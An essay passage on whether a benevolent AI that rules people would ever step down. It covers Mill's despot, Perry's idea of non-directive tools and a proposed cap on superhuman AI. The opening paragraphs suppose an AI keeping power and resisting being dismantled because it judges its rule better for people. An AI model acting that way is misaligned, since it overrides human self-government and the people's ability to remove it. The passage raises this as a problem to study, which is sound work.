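But like a selfish despot, a benevolent AI might have a motive to keep ruling, though the motive would be everyone else's benefit rather than its own. However well people learned to govern themselves, they would make mistakes that the AI could have prevented, so every year it would have a reason to put off leaving. It would leave only if it thought independence mattered more than preventing those mistakes, or if its makers had set a date for it to leave.

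For the AI to leave, its makers would also have to dismantle it, or it would have to dismantle itself, and people would have to refrain from building another the next time things went badly. If it only fell silent and could return whenever it disliked the results, people would again be living under Mill's despot, who keeps his power even when he doesn't use it.

In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, the psychology researcher Miya Perry (2023) thinks that asking how to make AI benevolent already gives it the moral decisions. She proposes instead tools that help people notice options they have overlooked. Her example is a chatbot that asks a miserable young man, Jimmy, when he has felt like this before and what those occasions had in common. The chatbot has no goals for him and no power over him, so it grants him no freedom that it could later take back, but it also couldn't stop him from gambling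 away his house.

Sparrow concludes that if AI research might lead to a superintelligence, we should reconsider doing it at all. A less drastic alternative is to limit how far AI exceeds human ability, as Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it.
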